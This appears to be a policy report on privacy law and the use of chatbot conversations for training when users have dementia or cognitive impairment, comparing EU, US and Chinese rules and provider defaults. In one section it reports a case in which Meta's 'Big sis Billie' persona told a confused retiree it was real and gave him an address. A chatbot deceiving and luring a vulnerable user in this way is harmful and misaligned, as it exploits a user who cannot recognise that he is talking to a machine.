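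The GDPR has no general rule on who may exercise these rights for an adult who lacks capacity, so this depends on national law. The British data protection regulator considers it reasonable to assume that an attorney or court-appointed deputy for somebody's property and affairs can request that person's data. If Joan made Alison her financial attorney to pay the bills, Alison might also be able to request the call about the fall. She would have to act in her mother's best interests, but the company may have no way to check her motives. Joan could reduce the risk by adding an instruction about her recordings to the power of attorney while she still has capacity.

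The company should make it easy for Pat and other people around Joan to restrict the use of her data, and much harder for them to obtain copies. Erasure needs more caution than a pause, because a nephew who was taking Joan's money would have good reason to ask the company to delete every call in which she mentions it. The company should pause its use of the data when an informal helper asks, keep the recordings secure, and erase them only when Joan or somebody with authority asks, or when it no longer has a lawful reason to keep them.

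The GDPR also lets countries allow qualified non-profit bodies to bring complaints without an individual's instructions, and the Cologne case shows that a consumer group can challenge a company's training plans before they take effect. A dementia charity with that power could challenge a company on behalf of users who will never read a privacy policy or know that anyone has used their calls.

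## United States law: HIPAA and what it leaves out

The GDPR covers anyone who records Joan's calls, whether the phone came from a clinic or a shop. In the United States, which law applies depends largely on who supplied the phone. The main federal law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to some organisations but not to others that may hold the same information.

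HHS lists three kinds of organisation that HIPAA applies to directly, called covered entities: health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and health care providers that carry out standard transactions electronically, such as billing an insurer. HIPAA also applies to their business associates, the outside firms that handle patients' information for them. The law covers protected health information, which is identifiable information these organisations hold about someone's health, care or payment for care.

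Suppose a patient types, "I fell on Sunday and I can't remember whether I took my tablets." HIPAA protects that sentence if her hospital provides the chatbot, but not if she types it into a consumer chatbot, even if the same company built both. OpenAI sells both kinds. Its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* explains that HIPAA does not apply to its consumer health product and directs hospitals and insurers to ChatGPT for Healthcare, which comes with the contract that HIPAA requires between a covered entity and a business associate.

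HIPAA covers some care homes, but not necessarily all. A nursing home that bills Medicare electronically is a covered entity, but an assisted-living residence that takes only private payments may not be.

### What a clinic can do without a signature

A covered entity may use protected health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. A clinic's chatbot can therefore answer her, keep notes for the next conversation and pass a worrying exchange to a nurse. The clinic can also alert someone who can help if she is in serious and imminent danger. Staff should use no more information than they need, except when treating her.

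This arrangement helps patients with dementia because they don't lose care when they can no longer sign a form. But their objections have little force, because a clinic can usually refuse a patient's request to restrict how it uses her information.

Health care operations include improving the quality of care, provided that gaining generalizable knowledge is not the main purpose. A clinic that adjusts a model for its own patients can fairly argue that this is quality improvement. The argument is much weaker for a vendor that wants a better product to sell elsewhere. As a business associate, the vendor may use or share patient data only as its contract allows and, except for some tasks in running its own business, only in ways the clinic itself could.

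### Who signs for a patient who cannot

For most other uses, the clinic needs a written authorisation. The form must state what information it covers, who will disclose and receive it, for what purpose, and when the permission ends. It must also disclose any payment the clinic receives for the information. The patient can revoke her authorisation only in writing, and revoking it does not undo what the clinic has already done in reliance on it. Withdrawing consent is easier under the GDPR, which is better for a patient who can still say "stop" but can no longer write a letter.

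HIPAA is clearer than the GDPR about who acts for an adult who lacks capacity. Under 45 CFR 164.502(g), a covered entity must generally treat a patient's personal representative as the patient. According to HHS, a personal representative is someone with legal authority to make the patient's health care decisions, such as a court-appointed guardian or a person with a health care power of attorney. Who has that authority depends on state law. Where state law allows relatives to decide for an incapacitated patient, a daughter may qualify without any document, unlike in England.

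The representative's power over information is only as broad as her power over health care. In an example from HHS, someone whose power of attorney covers only life support can see the records relevant to that decision but cannot authorise the release of information for marketing. A legal guardian with broad authority counts as the patient for all purposes under the rule, which would seem to include authorising the release of the patient's conversations to a developer. HIPAA doesn't require the guardian to ask what the patient wants, and the patient's objection doesn't cancel the guardian's authorisation. Minnesota's rule for cameras in care-home rooms, under which a guardian cannot override a resident's refusal, would be a good addition.

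A provider may refuse to recognise a representative if it reasonably believes that she has abused or neglected the patient, or could endanger the patient, and that recognising her would not be in the patient's best interests. HHS gives the example of a doctor who refuses on these grounds to show an incapacitated elderly patient's records to a representative. Because the exception is limited to abuse, neglect and danger, it will rarely apply to a relative who is merely too curious.

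Relatives who are not personal representatives can still receive information relevant to their part in the patient's care. If the patient can decide, the provider has to give her a chance to object or reasonably infer that she does not object. If she cannot, the provider uses professional judgement about her best interests. HHS proposed in 2021 to replace that test with a "good faith belief", according to the law firm Fenwick. Staff could then tell the family about a fall more easily, but it would be harder to challenge staff who disclosed too much. HHS finalised its revision of the Privacy Rule in November 2026, so clinics should check the final wording of this test before they change how they deal with families.

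### Research without authorisation

Researchers who want identifiable conversations from a clinic need authorisation from each patient or the patient's representative, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the protected information. The researchers need a plan to protect the identifying details and destroy them as early as possible, and must give written assurance that they will not reuse the information improperly.

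These conditions concern privacy, but the Common Rule has separate conditions on people's rights and welfare, and many university studies must meet both. Neither waiver requires a representative for a patient who lacks capacity. A researcher seeking authorisation for such a patient must find a representative to sign it, but under a waiver could include the same patient without one.

As a halfway option, a clinic can share a limited data set without patients' authorisation. It must remove names, contact details and other direct identifiers but can leave in dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations.

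### Two ways to de-identify a conversation

De-identification matters most for model training, because HIPAA doesn't restrict what anyone does with properly de-identified information. HHS accepts two methods.

The first is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that the expected recipient would have only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the same transcripts.

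The second is safe harbour, under which the clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Covering relatives matters in conversations that are largely about family.

| What has to go | Kinds | An example from a companion's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | The caller's own name, or her daughter's |
| Places smaller than a state | 1 | A street or town; the first three digits of a postcode can stay if that area has more than 20,000 people |
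| Dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 | 1 | The date of a fall |
| Telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses | 3 | The number the companion rings |
| Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | 5 | A number the caller reads aloud |
| Vehicle and device identifiers | 2 | The phone's serial number |
| Web and internet protocol addresses | 2 | The provider's connection logs |
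| Biometric identifiers, including voice prints | 1 | A digital profile of the caller's voice |
| Full-face photographs and similar images | 1 | A picture on the account |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | 1 | The customer's account code |

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. If an employee recognises a former postmistress from her stories, removing her name is not enough.

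Original recordings are hard to de-identify under safe harbour because a voice is distinctive and anyone with the recording could make a voice print from it. A vendor might argue that an ordinary recording is not itself a voice print, which is a measurement taken from a voice. A cautious clinic would still release transcripts instead, or ask an expert to assess the audio.

A vendor may de-identify a clinic's records only if its contract allows it. If the contract also lets the vendor use the de-identified records for its own purposes, the vendor can train on them without authorisation from the patient or her representative, and HIPAA gives the patient no right to refuse. HHS defends de-identification on the grounds that it reduces privacy risks and supports useful studies, but acknowledges that some risk remains. That defence is weaker when a vendor trains a commercial model on whole conversations,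 because the patient may object to the use itself, even if nobody could recognise her.

### Records that leave HIPAA's protection

The revised Privacy Rule will make it easier for records to leave HIPAA's protection. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule cuts the deadline for answering patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, with compliance due by 19 July. The rule also provides for free transfers to personal health apps and for sharing with social care services, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). Patients should benefit from faster access and free transfers, but HIPAA does not protect records once they are in a consumer app, and a personal representative can generally request a transfer for a patient who does not know the app exists.

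The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its general power over deceptive and unfair practices against many of the companies that receive this information. Breaking a privacy promise can be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

Neither test requires consent, and the FTC has no procedure for a consumer who cannot give it. But under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of a targeted group, such as elderly people, would understand a company's claims. A company that sells an AI companion for people with dementia could therefore find it hard to defend an explanation that only a healthy adult would follow. This argument is largely untested for AI conversations.

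The FTC's remedies can extend to models as well as data. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition algorithms developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users. But an individual customer cannot demand this remedy, because the FTC chooses its own cases.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers vendors of personal health records that aren't covered by HIPAA. A personal health record must be electronic, able to draw information from several sources, and managed by or mainly for the individual. An AI companion that combines a user's calls with readings from her pill dispenser might qualify, while one that only stores calls might not.

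A breach under this rule includes theft by hackers and disclosure without the individual's authorisation. In 2023 the FTC enforced the rule against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had shared customers' health information with advertising companies. Vendors must notify the people affected within 60 days. If an affected person has died, the notice can go to their next of kin, but the rule has no equivalent provision for a living person who cannot understand the notice.

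### State laws and companion chatbots

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, is much closer to the GDPR. It covers information that identifies someone's past, present or future health, including conclusions that a company infers from other data. Its definition of collecting includes almost any processing. A company needs consent to collect this information and separate consent to share it, unless the collection or sharing is necessary for a product or service the person has requested.

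Consent must be informed, specific and voluntary, and accepting general terms of use does not count. People can demand deletion of their data and can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act exempts information that HIPAA already protects. It also exempts de-identified data, but only if the company publicly promises not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients to the same conditions, which HIPAA's safe harbour does not require.

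The act has no specific procedure for an adult who cannot consent. A guardian may be able to act for that person under other state law, but a provider would have to determine whether that is the case. Connecticut's general privacy law is clearer because it lets a guardian or conservator exercise a person's data rights.

Recent chatbot laws mostly deal with other dangers. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure if a reasonable person would be misled. That standard may not help someone who mistakes an obvious computer voice for her neighbour's. California also requires regular reminders for users the operator knows are children, but not for adults known to have dementia.

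A 2025 Utah law comes closer to protecting conversations by limiting the sale and sharing of what users tell mental health chatbots, but it covers only products that offer something like therapy. None of these three laws stops a company from training its own model on users' conversations, and none names adults with cognitive impairment. Federal regulators and lawmakers have also focused on children. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers and how they use conversation data. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the next month, also concerned minors.

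### What OpenAI promised about health conversations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched health AI products between January and March 2026. Christakis found in *The health AI agent rush* that all five companies promised not to train on health data and that none of the products operated as a HIPAA-covered entity. The promises did not necessarily rule out using the data for product analytics or quality improvement, and Amazon described training on "abstracted patterns" without directly identifying information.

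OpenAI has since weakened its promise. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space for health questions and stated that "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models." By the wider American launch in July, people could use their connected medical records anywhere in ChatGPT. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it would not train on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's training setting, but other health conversations followed that setting.

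OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, removed that protection from conversations that refer to connected records. These conversations "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". The synced records themselves are still excluded.

| Date in 2026 | Conversations that use connected records | Other conversations about health |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Not used for training in the Health space | Not used for training in the Health space |
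| 23 July | Not used for training, whatever the setting | Depends on the user's setting |
| 19 November | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting |

This reverses the July promise. Excluding the records protects less than it appears to, because a user may repeat a test result when asking about it, and ChatGPT may repeat it in its answer. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) says that training is on for consumer accounts unless the user turns it off, and off by default for business accounts. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported the January promise, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported the July one. Neither report can be relied on for the current terms.

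The notice discloses the change, users can refuse, and training on real conversations may improve OpenAI's answers about health. But a user who relied on the July promise now has to find a setting that previously made no difference to these conversations. Someone with memory loss may remember the promise and never learn that it has changed. The notice does not limit the change to conversations held after 19 November. If OpenAI trained on earlier conversations without asking, the FTC would have reason to look into it. In 2024, FTC staff warned that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

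### Joan's phone from a clinic and from a website

Suppose Joan lives in Seattle. In one case, a memory clinic that bills Medicare lends her the phone as part of her care and signs a business associate agreement with the phone company. In the other, Alison orders the same phone online.

| Use | Lent by the clinic | Bought online |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her | Treatment, so nobody has to sign | Allowed if picking up the handset counts as requesting the service |
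| Memory notes | Treatment | Allowed if the service needs them |
| Safety review | Treatment or quality improvement | Allowed if the service needs it; otherwise requires consent |
| Sharing with Alison | Joan can object while she has capacity; later Alison may become her personal representative | Probably requires Joan's separate consent, which she has refused |
| Research | Authorisation or a waiver | Joan's consent for identifiable calls |
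| Model training | Authorisation for identifiable calls; none for de-identified ones if the contract allows it | Joan's informed consent for identifiable calls |

The clinic's version is better for daily use because Joan can keep talking to the phone after she loses capacity, and the phone company is still limited in how it can use her words. The online company has a weaker basis for even the simplest call. Washington's exception covers a service requested by the person whose data the company processes, but Alison placed the order. Joan's picking up the phone can reasonably count as a request only while she knows she is talking to a computer.

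Joan's secret may be safer with the online company than with the clinic. Washington law lets adult children make health care decisions for an incapacitated patient if nobody with higher priority is available. Once Joan can no longer make those decisions, Alison could become her personal representative and ask the clinic for her records. If the clinic keeps transcripts and uses them in Joan's care, those records could include the call about the fall. The exception for abuse or endangerment would not help, because Alison is not dangerous. The clinic could avoid this by keeping a short clinical note when one is needed and deleting the full transcript on a regular schedule, before anyone asks for it.

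The online company needs Joan's informed consent to train on identifiable calls. She can't give it because she believes the company could take everything back, and Alison's acceptance of the terms doesn't replace Joan's consent. The clinic's phone company can avoid needing consent by removing the identifiers, if its contract allows that. The clinic should therefore forbid the company to de-identify calls for its own purposes, because Joan won't read the contract and only the clinic is in a position to refuse for her.

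If Joan lived in a state without a law like Washington's, the clinic would have the same HIPAA obligations, but the online company could write terms that allowed training by default. She would then depend mainly on general consumer protection law and on the company keeping its promises.

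## General chatbots that do not know a user is impaired

Joan's phone company knows it sells to people with dementia. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI usually cannot tell which of their users have it, and some users have an impairment that no doctor has diagnosed yet. These companies give every adult the same terms and settings, and leave users to find out how their conversations are used.

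### A man who said he was confused

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit "Big sis Billie" in New York. Billie was a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered through Facebook Messenger. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with Wongbandue's family and transcripts of his chats. Wongbandue had had a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

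The exchange runs to about a thousand words. It began when Bue typed the letter "T", apparently by accident. His messages were often garbled. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot said it was real, and later gave him an address and a door code. Bue fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

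A line at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" in small type and a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, stayed under the name.

Horwitz reports how the chatbot behaved but not what Meta later did with the conversation. The case still matters for data use because some obvious safeguards would not have protected Bue. He had no dementia diagnosis to declare, and his family could not have changed a setting for him because they learned about Billie only when they opened his phone the day after his fall. The only warning Meta could have had was in the messages.

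### How common this is

One death is little evidence of how many impaired people use general chatbots. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi, 2026) reports a survey of 286 older people in the United Kingdom. Of the 92 with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, 13 (14.1%) used generative AI, compared with 13.9% of the 194 healthy people. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, and most users used it less than once a month.

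Thirteen users are too few to support detailed conclusions, and an online survey misses many people with more advanced dementia. But the result weakens the assumption that impairment keeps people away from these products. An 82-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment explained that he could not treat chatbots as machines and had to treat them as human beings cleverer than he was.

In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 19% of Americans aged 65 and over used ChatGPT, 11% used Gemini and 10% used Meta AI. There are about 60 million Americans of that age, so more than 11 million of them use ChatGPT. If only one in a hundred of those users had a significant impairment, that would be over 110,000 people. Older people can also come across a chatbot without looking for one, because Meta puts its own inside Messenger, next to chats with friends and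 family.

Both surveys provide little information about younger adults with an intellectual disability or a brain injury. Younger users with these conditions could easily outnumber older users with cognitive impairment, because 61% of Americans under 30 use ChatGPT.

### What providers do by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from six American developers, including six from OpenAI alone, for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the study behind Stanford HAI's warning about chatbots. Most of the documents dated from May 2025. They concluded that all six developers train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training, so the conclusion about Amazon rests on a notice inside its chatbot.

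*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five services in February 2026. The first five rows below come from that study, and the last three come from King and colleagues.

| Service | Training on chats by default | How a user can stop it | The catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI use that whole conversation anyway |
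| Gemini | Generally yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | New chats no longer stay in the user's history |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" | Leaving it on extends storage from 30 days to five years |
| Grok | Yes | Change a privacy setting on X, or a separate one on grok.com | A feedback click overrides the choice, as with ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek | The policy allows training, but the default is unclear | The policy mentions an opt-out without clearly describing the setting | The company does not explain what the user would lose |
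| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | Meta keeps some chats indefinitely |
| Copilot | Yes | Use the opt-out | Microsoft also trains on data from some of its other products |
| Nova | Yes, according to the notice in the chatbot | Not specified | Amazon keeps some chats indefinitely |

Companies change these terms often, so anyone advising a user should check the current ones. The default has remained, though, and under OpenAI's November 2026 notice, whether the company trains on health conversations still depends on the ChatGPT setting.

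OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, treat a feedback click as permission to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has switched training off. A person with cognitive impairment might press the thumbs-up because the answer was kind, or because her finger slipped. Someone who helped her change the setting would see that it was still off and have no reason to suspect that the conversation could be used for training.

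Anthropic also links training to storage, which creates a separate problem. When a user chooses whether to help improve Claude, she may not realize that she is also choosing whether the company may keep her conversations for 30 days or five years. She can end the five-year storage early by deleting a conversation, if she remembers it. If she reopens an old chat, even just to reread it, her current training setting applies to it.

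Neither comparison covers what a provider does when a user cannot consent or when a guardian writes on the user's behalf. King and colleagues compare whether the companies accept teenagers, but they have no equivalent category for adults who lack capacity. Christakis studies ordinary adult users and excludes minors. A guardian who wants to switch off training or ask what data the company holds would therefore have to look through each provider's terms, and may end up logging in as the user.

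Providers can exclude whole groups of users from training. Microsoft does not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Providers generally do not train on business customers' data unless the customer asks to be included. These exclusions rely on account details such as date of birth or subscription type, but nothing in an account records that a user's memory is failing.

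### Why switching it off is so hard

Suppose Joan also has ChatGPT on a tablet and asks it about bus times, her pills and whether her daughter is cross with her. To keep those chats out of training, she has to suspect that training happens, find the right menu, understand what the switch does and leave it off.

People with cognitive impairment can find even a familiar task hard to follow through. Rogers and colleagues asked people who use web search to rate their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 5. Healthy people averaged 4.8 for being able to remember what they were searching for, and people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment averaged 4.0. The impaired group also reported feeling lost more often, averaging 2.39 against 1.53. Nearly all of them had searched the web before, whereas few people of any age practise using privacy menus.

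The switch Joan would need to turn off is labelled "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this wording guilt-shaming because it presents a company's interest as a public good and makes refusal feel selfish. Joan, who gave blood for thirty years, would probably leave the switch on without learning from the label what she could not take back.

Teaching people with cognitive impairment about AI may not help them much. A 67-year-old man with dysexecutive syndrome, which impairs planning and self-control, told Rogers and colleagues that he would gladly attend AI training. He added, "The problem is being able to remember... what you've learned."

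An opt-out has one advantage over a page of repeated choices because the switch should stay where someone leaves it. Pat could turn it off for Joan in two minutes, so it protects people who have someone like Pat to help them. On Gemini, however, turning off "Keep Activity" also stops new chats from being saved. This is a minor inconvenience for a healthy user, but Joan would lose the record she could check to see that she has already asked about the bus. The temporary chats that several services offer have the same drawback, and she would have to choose one every time.

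Healthy people often misunderstand the privacy risks too. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of them. But a healthy user who later reads a newspaper story about training can switch it off, and the default relies on people being able to do this. If someone with dementia cannot follow the story, or forgets it within hours, her conversations continue to be used for training for as long as she uses the product.

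### The trouble with detecting impairment

A company that wanted to exclude impaired users' conversations from training would first have to identify those users. Hardly any of them will have told the company about their impairment, so it would have to infer a health condition from the way people write or speak, using signs such as repeated questions, missing words or a date that is wrong by ten years.

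In Europe, an inference that Joan is impaired would itself be health data. To avoid training on her words when she cannot consent, the company would first have to screen them for signs of impairment, which she cannot consent to either and which is arguably more intrusive. Many people would mind a secret dementia test more than training. The result would also be valuable to an insurer, an advertiser or a fraudster.

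It is unclear what the company should then tell her. A pop-up saying her sentences suggest dementia would be cruel, and often wrong. If the company says nothing, it holds a suspicion about her brain that she and her doctor don't have. Bue's family might have been grateful for a warning while he waited for his screening, but it would have exposed his private messages. Some other users would be hiding from the relatives the company warned.

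Detecting impairment would also not establish whether a user understands training. Bue wrote "I had a stroke," but many people with full capacity could write the same. His repeated questions about whether Billie was real were better evidence that he did not understand what he was dealing with.

Software's accuracy at detecting dementia from language depends heavily on the test. In the 2020 ADReSS contest, which used the old recordings of people describing a kitchen scene, the strongest entry classified about nine in ten of the 48 test speakers correctly. Newer models may well do better. But everyone in that contest described the same picture, researchers already knew who had Alzheimer's disease, and half of the speakers had it. Chatbot users write about whatever they like, and a second language, a spelling checker or alcohol may affect how they write. There seems to be no accuracy figure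 for identifying impaired users from ordinary chatbot conversations.

Emory University's agent that interviews patients before clinic visits does not fill this gap. Breithaupt and colleagues compared the symptoms its interviews drew out with those drawn out by specialists' interviews. The patients had come for a memory assessment and knew what the questions were for.

### What a detector would do to 100,000 users

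Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 1% are impaired. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the impaired users) and a specificity of 90% (it correctly clears 90% of everyone else). These figures are invented, but the sensitivity and specificity would be respectable for a screening test.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
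| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 800 of the 1,000 impaired users and misses 200. It also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 unimpaired users, so only about one flag in 13 is correct. Because unimpaired users outnumber impaired ones by 99 to 1, even a 10% false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If specificity rose from 90% to 99%, false flags would fall to 990, but more than half of all flags would still be wrong.

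General chatbots are close to the worst place to use a dementia detector. On a companion phone where half the customers have dementia, 89% of the people the same detector flagged would have the condition.

Regular use raises the risk of a false flag. If the detector judged each conversation separately and made independent errors, a healthy user would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag in ten conversations. Real errors would not be independent, because the same odd spelling or unfamiliar dialect would trigger the detector repeatedly. The false flags would therefore be concentrated on fewer people, including some with dyslexia and some writing in a foreign language.

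The harm of a false flag depends on what the company does with it. If the company only drops the conversation from the training set, a healthy user won't notice and the developer loses a little data. If it restricts her account, notifies a relative or keeps the label on file, 9,900 mistakes would be unacceptable. A detector this crude might be tolerable only for excluding conversations from training.

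The 200 missed users are also a problem, because a company that claimed to exclude vulnerable users would be wrong about a fifth of them. A detector that looks for muddled language would tend to miss people with a brain injury who write fluently, so it would be wrong most often about people whose difficulties are hardest to see.

### Protection without a diagnosis

The simplest alternative is to leave training off until a user turns it on. King and colleagues recommend that policymakers require this for everyone. Joan's chats would then stay out of training if she did nothing, and the company would not need to know anything about her health. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until September 2025, so a leading developer can compete with training off by default. Its change of policy suggests, however, that the data are valuable.

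Opt-in can still fail, because a confused user may press "yes" to make a box go away. If one in ten of the 1,000 impaired users did that, conversations from 100 of them would end up in the training data, half as many users as the detector misses. If three in ten did, opt-in would do worse than the detector. The request therefore must not block the chat, and closing it must count as a refusal.

A provider could also ask everyone who agrees to let it train on their chats, "If you delete a chat after we have trained on it, does it come out of the model?" Anyone who answers wrong would see a short explanation and could try again or leave training off. This would check whether people understand the decision without the provider having to guess who is impaired. Nobody seems to have tried it on a large chatbot, and some users would just guess the answer.

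Letting a user or carer declare an impairment in the settings is more respectful than detecting it, but it reaches fewer people because someone has to notice the impairment, admit it and find the form. Bue's family would have had no chance to do this. A user should not have to disclose a diagnosis to a technology company to get privacy, so the setting would be better labelled "keep my chats out of training", with no reason required.

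A carer's version should only restrict the use of data, and should not change what the chatbot will discuss. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who had used generative AI for health or companionship. Protective features such as limits on the AI's answers and oversight by carers helped people with severe impairment, but could restrict the autonomy of those with mild impairment. As impairment worsened, this conflict between protection and autonomy became harder to see because users took less part in decisions. Information about 14 of the 45 came only from relatives or doctors, so the study gives better evidence of what mildly impaired users resent than of what severely impaired users want.

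Developers can filter chats by content without judging whether the user is impaired. King and colleagues want developers to remove sensitive details, including health data, from chats by default, and found that only Microsoft's policies explicitly described removing some personal information. A filter would catch "I had a stroke" but would probably miss Joan's account of lending her neighbour £400, which reveals nothing medical but could hurt her much more. A stricter filter that drops whole conversations touching on health, money or family would protect her better, but it would also exclude much of what people use chatbots for.

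Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for such topics, a clearly labelled place in the chatbot with no training or advertising, short storage and very little human review. This would suit people who know when they are about to say something private. Joan tends to bring up private matters in the middle of a chat about buses, and to use the mode she would have to notice that she was about to do so. It would help her more if it turned on automatically when the conversation moved to health and stayed on until the conversation ended.

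The last option keeps the detector but does not store its results. When the company prepares a training set, software scores each conversation, discards the doubtful ones and deletes the scores, so that no profile of Joan builds up. This is much better than storing a flag, but each score is still an inference about her health, which European law would regulate even if the score existed for only a second. Outsiders would also find the process hard to check because the company would have deleted the evidence, though it could publish how many conversations it dropped and test the software on volunteers. The company would also have to ensure that nobody could work out which conversations were flagged by comparing the training set with the full list of chats.

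Opt-in consent for everyone, with a strict content filter for those who agree, is probably the best combination for a general chatbot because it requires the least knowledge of who is impaired. An impairment detector that keeps no record of its results might identify some people who pressed "yes" without understanding it, but a company that uses one should say so before asking for consent.

### China's rules for human-like AI

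China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and tools that answer factual questions.

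The measures would cover a persona like Billie if a company offered it to the public in China, but not a chatbot that only tells Joan about buses. A general chatbot can do both jobs, and a lonely user may start confiding in a reference tool without the company intending it. The more general the product, the harder it will be to say when the rules begin to apply.

Article 16 forbids providers to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it. Separate consent means agreeing to this use in particular, not just accepting the general terms. The draft rule covered conversation data more broadly. Under the final rule, Joan's remark about her fall should count as sensitive because it concerns her health, while her stories about the choir may be available for training without separate consent. The provider also has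 to filter out the sensitive remarks, and this has the same weaknesses as other content filtering. The draft would have been easier to follow and safer for people who reveal things indirectly.

The measures do not specify who can give this consent for an adult who lacks capacity. According to the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), parents or guardians must consent to the processing of data about children under 14. For adults, the measures mention guardians only as people whose details the provider may collect and whom it must contact in an emergency, such as a threat to the user's life or a major financial loss. A guardian's power to consent to training would have to come from other Chinese law.

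Article 15 requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help. Age is easy to establish, and using it spares providers from guessing about a person's health, but it is a poor substitute for capacity. The article leaves out younger people with impairments, such as a 30-year-old with a serious brain injury, and gives warnings to older people who don't need them. A warning is also a weak safeguard for an older user who is impaired, because she has to understand and remember it. The article adds no stricter condition for training on her conversations. Treating old age as a sign of vulnerability may also encourage providers to assume that older people cannot decide for themselves.

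Some of the other articles would do more for impaired users because they apply regardless of age or diagnosis. Article 8 bans emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm them, which describes Billie's invitation fairly well. Article 18 requires providers to make clear that the user is talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, to remind her how long she has been using the service. Article 19 requires the service to stop when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and forbids it to keep her talking.

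The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would be a greater threat to a large provider.

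## Storing, de-identifying and deleting the conversations

Whichever country's law applies, a company can honour a refusal only if it can still find the conversation. Finding it gets harder at each step from the conversation in Joan's kitchen to a trained model, because most steps create another copy.

### From the kitchen to the model

The call about Joan's fall could be copied to several places. The speech recogniser may belong to another company, which could keep its own copy. The provider saves the transcript in her call history. Software condenses it into a memory note, perhaps "fell Sunday, don't tell Alison", and a backup system copies everything overnight. A safety filter detects the word "fell" and sends the transcript to a human reviewer.

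If the provider trains on calls, another program copies the transcript into a pool of possible training data. The program removes identifying details and replaces Joan's account number with a random code. A separate key records which code is hers. Engineers remove duplicates and bad recordings, then finalize the training set. Training begins some weeks later.

| Stage | Where the call is | What deletion can still do |
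|---|---|---|
| Recording | The phone, the speech recogniser and the language model | Remove it completely, if every company discards its copy |
| Storage | Call history, memory notes and backups | Remove it completely, once the backups expire |
| Human review | Review queue and safety records | Remove the copies, but not what the reviewer remembers |
| De-identification | The training pool, under a code | Remove it completely while the key exists |
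| Filtering | The final training set, perhaps also at a contractor | The same, if the contractor complies |
| Training | The model's parameters, as well as the files | Remove the files only |
| Release | Other companies' copies of the model, and models built from it | Remove the files only |

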